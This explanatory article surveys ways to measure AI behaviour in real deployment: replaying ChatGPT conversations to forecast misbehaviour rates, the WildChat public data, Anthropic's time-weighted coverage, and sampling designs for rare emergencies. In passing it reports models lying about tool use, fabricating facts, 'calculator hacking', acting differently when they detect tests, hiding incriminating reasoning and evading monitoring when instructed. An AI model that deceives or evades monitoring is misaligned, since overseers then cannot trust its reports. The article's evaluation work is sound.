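OpenAI calls its version of this idea Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

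1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each listed kind occurs, using fixed grading instructions. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

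If 12 of 100,000 regenerated replies contain hateful content, for example, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used an AI grader to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content, fabricated facts and lying about tool use.

Because the messages are a random sample, common uses count for more than rare ones. This replaces the test designers' mix of questions with the mix people bring. That was the first of the three changes that lowered the invented assistant's accuracy from 94.7% to 74.7%. The simulation doesn't account for the other two, stakes and reliance.

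Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to detect, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the most favorable result, the simulation correctly predicted whether 12 of 13 rates (92%) would rise or fall. These were the rates, among nine kinds of disallowed content, that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test showed no change.

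With the smaller changes included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 of the 27 changes, and the usual test 16. When the researchers added misbehavior that the usual test has no scores for, such as deception, the simulation still predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. The simulation's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, where a factor of 2 would mean forecasting 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 5 or 20. The following are some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations people had with GPT-5.2.

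| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm content | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

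A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but overall it didn't. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. Its result on those 11 is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the changes were large, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

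The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates across three releases. This correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning that a rate may be about to change, as it was for lying about tools, than as a precise estimate of the new rate.

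It can also uncover new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they checked only one fairly common behavior, and did so after the fact.

### Do people's questions change with the model?

The researchers separated two sources of error. They first had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users and compared the results with its real replies. Any difference must come from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that don't work as they do in ChatGPT. Vafa and colleagues' point that people ask different models different things bears on the second source, the change in conversations. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to its own users with its answers to GPT-5.2's users.

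Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. The change in conversations altered the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. This moderate effect is some of the most direct evidence on how much a new model's results depend on changes in what people ask it. But GPT-5.4 did much the same things for its users as GPT-5.2 had. If a new model could manage someone's bank account, conversations with older models that lacked this ability would hardly test it.

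People's use of a model also changes while the model stays the same. The rates often varied more from week to week with one model than between that model and the next, although updates to OpenAI's instructions for the model may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. That should usually help, but even last week's conversations will contain few questions about a war or flood that began after the sample ended.

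OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of only 1.2. This suggests that the simulation has become more realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This was a real loss, because part of the method's appeal is that anyone with the data can compare a forecast with what happened.

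### What the counts leave out

Deployment Simulation counts behaviors, not their consequences. In the table above, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content about 30 times as often as disallowed self-harm content. The two categories would therefore do equal total harm only if one self-harm violation did as much damage as about 30 sexual-content violations.

OpenAI mostly avoids this problem by reporting each kind of violation separately, but any overall comparison still has it. The company predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5, with the rate of disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% and the rate of disallowed responses about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Based on these rounded figures, there would be 20 more violations of the first kind and 10 fewer of the second per 100,000 replies. That change does more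 good than harm only if a disallowed mental health response is more than twice as harmful as a disallowed sexual one.

The simulation also can't show what people would do with the replies, because no user sees them. A fabricated fact counts the same whether the user would have dismissed it or put it in a court filing.

For the same reason, the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. Some of the sampled messages come late in long conversations, so the test may detect safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer. But it will miss cases in which the new model's own earlier replies would have led the user toward something dangerous. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

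The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history. Someone with an embarrassing symptom might well use a Temporary Chat or attach a photo. If so, the sample contains too few of the conversations in which people have the most at stake, though no one outside OpenAI can check this.

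#### Agents

AI agents are harder to simulate because they act as well as write. Letting an unreleased model edit real files or send real messages could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. When the imitating model had the code and records, the third model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, that fell to 11.6%.

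OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from graders missing misbehavior, although OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved.

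### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat these tests because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations. Researchers collected these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts.

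The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when they used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private ones. That is surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations are two to three years old. About two-thirds of them contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

WildChat is less useful for choosing between models. Its predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its errors were about 37 times as large for misbehavior connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work, as for other categories, probably because WildChat contains so few conversations of that kind.

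Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from an honest mistake. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, withholding the reasoning made forecasts of deception and similar misbehavior only somewhat worse on average, raising the error factor from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Anyone can use WildChat, so it allows comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, a set of invented high-stakes scenarios developed by Anthropic, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Everyday prompts may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as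 making things up, may largely determine both rankings, in which case neither shows which model is safest in a rare emergency.

### Weighting success by working time

Anthropic took a different approach in a January 2026 report, asking how much of a worker's day Claude could handle. Counting tasks isn't enough, because some take up most of the day and others a few minutes. Its measure, called effective AI coverage, is

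effective coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate)

where the sum covers all the tasks in an occupation. A task's share of working time depends on how often workers do it and how long it takes. Anthropic takes the frequencies from O*NET, a US government database that surveys workers, and the durations from its own earlier estimates. The success rates come from a sample of a million conversations on Claude.ai in one week of November 2025.

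Suppose a clerk has nine tasks. She spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week entering data, where Claude succeeds 80% of the time, and 4 hours on another task, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody uses Claude for the other seven. Claude covers two of her nine tasks, or 22%, but its effective coverage is (24 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 40, or 53%.

Anthropic found that Claude does well at data entry workers' largest task. By contrast, Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

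Weighting tasks by time is a clear improvement on counting them equally, but it doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each one. A nurse may need only a minute to check a dose that could kill a patient, and that check counts for less in effective coverage than an hour of routine paperwork.

#### Who decides that a task succeeded

As in its March report, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation was successful. By this measure, the success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% for requests that businesses and developers sent through their own software. Anthropic compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and describes Claude's as accurate in direction but not exact.

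Even a fairly good judge can distort the measured success rate. Suppose Claude recognizes 90% of its successes but passes 30% of its failures. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), so a measured 67% implies a true rate of about 62%. If Claude passes only 10% of its failures, the same 67% implies a true rate of about 71%. Without knowing the judge's error rates, we can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

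It would be more worrying if Claude missed more failures in some kinds of work than in others. When code fails, the user often comes back with an error message, but if Claude misreads a contract, its answer may look fine to both of them until there is a dispute. Claude could then overestimate its success most where people are least able to spot its mistakes, and weighting by time would not correct this.

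#### Tasks that people chose to bring

Anthropic acknowledges that its success rates reflect users' judgment as well as Claude's ability, because people decide which tasks to give Claude. If workers use Claude for half of their reports, and it succeeds with 80% of those but would succeed with only 40% of the rest, the correct rate for all reports is 60%. Effective coverage would instead apply the 80% to all the time they spend on reports.

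The 80% correctly describes the results people got when they relied on Claude, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what would happen if they gave Claude all their reports.

The same selection makes it hard to measure progress. In the business data, success fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, extending the trend suggests that success would fall to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours. Users there can correct Claude as they go, and may also choose tasks that benefit from correction. Anthropic points out that a better model might not improve these figures, because people might give it harder work.

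Many of the conversations also don't come from the workers in question. Work accounted for 46% of Claude.ai use, coursework for 19%, and personal use for 35%. Radiologists score high on effective coverage because Claude seems to succeed at interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports. But some of those conversations may be with patients asking about their own scans, which is a different task from making the diagnosis.

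Anthropic also used the success rates to revise its estimate of AI's effect on US labor productivity. It had first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. Multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate reduced this to 1.2 points based on Claude.ai use and 1.0 based on business use. The adjustment assumes that a failure saves no time, but a failure can also make work take longer, as it did for the programmers in METR's first trial. The lower estimates may therefore still be too high for work that is slow to check.

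### Why rare emergencies need their own sample

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use. They give each of the 980 routine conversations a weight of 1 and each of the 20 emergencies a weight of 50. The emergencies account for 1,000 of the total weight of 1,980, so just over half of the result depends on 20 conversations.

Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the effective sample size. If each result has variance σ² and the results are independent, the variance of their weighted average is σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n results has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

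n = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw is 1,980 and Σw² is 980 × 1 + 20 × 2,500, or 50,980. The effective sample size is 1,980² / 50,980, or about 77. The researchers tested 1,000 conversations, but their weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average of about 77 conversations.

They can avoid this with stratified testing, in which they choose how many conversations of each kind to test instead of leaving it to chance. For example, they might test 500 routine conversations and 500 emergencies, then combine the two averages using each kind's true share of the total weight, 49.5% and 50.5%. The effective sample size is then almost exactly 1,000.

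The formula assumes that routine and emergency results vary equally. If the model is as accurate as the invented assistant, with 96% on routine questions and 70% in emergencies, its emergency results vary more, so it makes sense to test even more emergencies.

| Routine conversations tested | Emergencies tested | Standard error of the weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20 | 5.2 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.1 points |
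| 295 | 705 | 1.0 points |

The expected weighted accuracy is 82.9% in every row. With the random sample, the estimate could easily be 10 points too high or too low. With 500 of each, it would rarely be off by more than about 2 points. Choosing the best possible split would improve the estimate very little beyond that, so researchers don't need to know the variances precisely.

The 500 emergencies have to be different cases, not variants of a few like those in the ChatGPT Health study. Researchers also need to know how common emergencies are and how much weight each deserves, because more testing makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct a wrong weight.

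#### Finding failures that a random sample misses

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. ChatGPT has so many users that such a failure could still happen regularly.

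Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a quick automated filter flags 1% of conversations, and that 1% contains 80% of the failures. A random sample of 100,000 would include about one failure. If the researchers instead test 50,000 flagged conversations and 50,000 unflagged ones, they should find about 40 failures.

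To correct for the extra flagged conversations, each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The 40 failures in the flagged group then add 0.8 per 100,000 to the estimated rate, which is the correct amount.

Stratified testing works very well for failures that researchers know how to look for, but much less well for those the filter misses. The researchers have only about a 10% chance of finding a missed failure among the 50,000 unflagged conversations. If they find none, their estimate will be a little too low, but a single one would add 1.98 per 100,000 and more than triple the estimate.

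### Testing people and AI together

Even a perfect sample of conversations leaves out what people do with the answers. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes to study this on a large scale through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University.

FRAME would give thousands of online participants realistic tasks and let them use an AI system however they like. It would record whether they used the system, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations, and whether they gave up and went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened in their own words. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks in parallel.

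The comparison would show how much lower the success rate is when people have access to a system than when it is used under ideal conditions. Suppose the scripted sessions succeed 90% of the time. Among participants, 60% use the AI and succeed 70% of the time, while the other 40% ignore it and succeed 50% of the time. The participants' overall success rate is 62%. Most tests of people using AI would report only the 70%, and a benchmark would report only the 90%.

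The 20-point difference between participants who used the AI and those who ignored it wouldn't show how much the AI helped. Measuring that would require a randomly assigned control group, like the one in Bean and colleagues' trial.

FRAME also plans to have both people and a language model classify what happened in every session, which is a sensible check on automated grading. If the model labels a session a success but the participant describes spending half an hour fixing the answer, researchers will know that grading by the model alone would have missed that extra work. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients did much better than real ones, which is a good reason to keep people in the test.

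FRAME is still a plan and has no results yet. Schwartz and Waters group its measures into six families, covering how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, risks, value to organizations, and effects on society. They deliberately leave the exact formulas for later. Until those exist, nobody can tell whether two researchers using FRAME's measures would reach the same conclusion.

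FRAME would use substitutes for real tasks. This would protect participants, since it would be unethical to make someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot to study dependence. It would also protect employers' data, because FRAME would recreate a workplace and recruit, say, qualified nurses instead of observing a real hospital. But FRAME would share the limits of other experiments with assigned scenarios, since a nurse in a simulated ward has no real patient at risk and doesn't choose her tasks.

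Large panels are also expensive. FRAME would run them centrally so that each organization doesn't have to recruit its own. Organizations would pay to sponsor trials, and Schwartz and Waters promise that sponsors won't control the methods, the analysis or the decision to publish. Sponsors could still influence the evidence by choosing which questions to pay for, since a company would have little reason to fund a test in the situation where it expects its product to do worst.

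Companies may also start working toward FRAME's measures once it publishes them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a simulated market of six AI companies and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the test questions and their weights secret reduced the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation, which involves no real customers, as a way to generate hypotheses, but the results suggest that secrecy isn't a complete solution. FRAME's plan to keep collecting new sessions might help, because companies would have no fixed set of questions to train on.

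### What a full study would record

None of these projects follows people from their decision to use AI to what happened afterward. That would require several kinds of information that conversation logs don't contain.

| What to record | Why it matters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions when people decided not to use AI | Shows whether they avoid it where it is weak | They leave no trace in the logs |
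| The conversation and the exact model | Shows what the AI contributed | Conversations are private and models change often |
| What people intended to do before asking | Helps show whether they followed the AI | Asking them may change what they do |
| The stakes, rated before the result is known | Provides the weights without hindsight | People disagree about them |
| The decision and its result | Shows whether things went well | Results may take months to appear |
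| The same information for people without AI | Provides the outside option | Some people must agree to go without |

Privacy is the hardest of these problems. OpenAI removes identifying information before it replays a conversation, which protects the user but makes it impossible to find out later whether she went to the hospital. Linking a conversation to a medical record would require her consent, and people who consent may have less sensitive conversations than those who refuse.

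Publishing only totals is safer, but it can hide the cases that matter most. Anthropic leaves out any combination of place and task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 users. This is a reasonable protection, but it would exclude a rare kind of emergency in a small country.

Information is also split between AI companies, which hold the conversations, and the hospitals, employers and users who know how things turned out. Users could donate their conversations to an independent group, which could then ask them about the results. This would still require volunteers, but not a company's permission.

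The study would also have to be large. Suppose 10,000 people take part, a random half have access to a chatbot, and 2% of each group, or 100 people, face an emergency during the study. If about 80% of those emergencies turn out well, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 11 percentage points, so the study could miss a substantial benefit or harm. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 137,000 participants.

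Researchers could save money by following up every emergency but only a small random share of routine uses, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They could also recruit people who are more likely to need urgent help, such as patients with severe asthma. The study would give a good estimate of the effect on those patients, but researchers would need other evidence to apply the result to everyone else.
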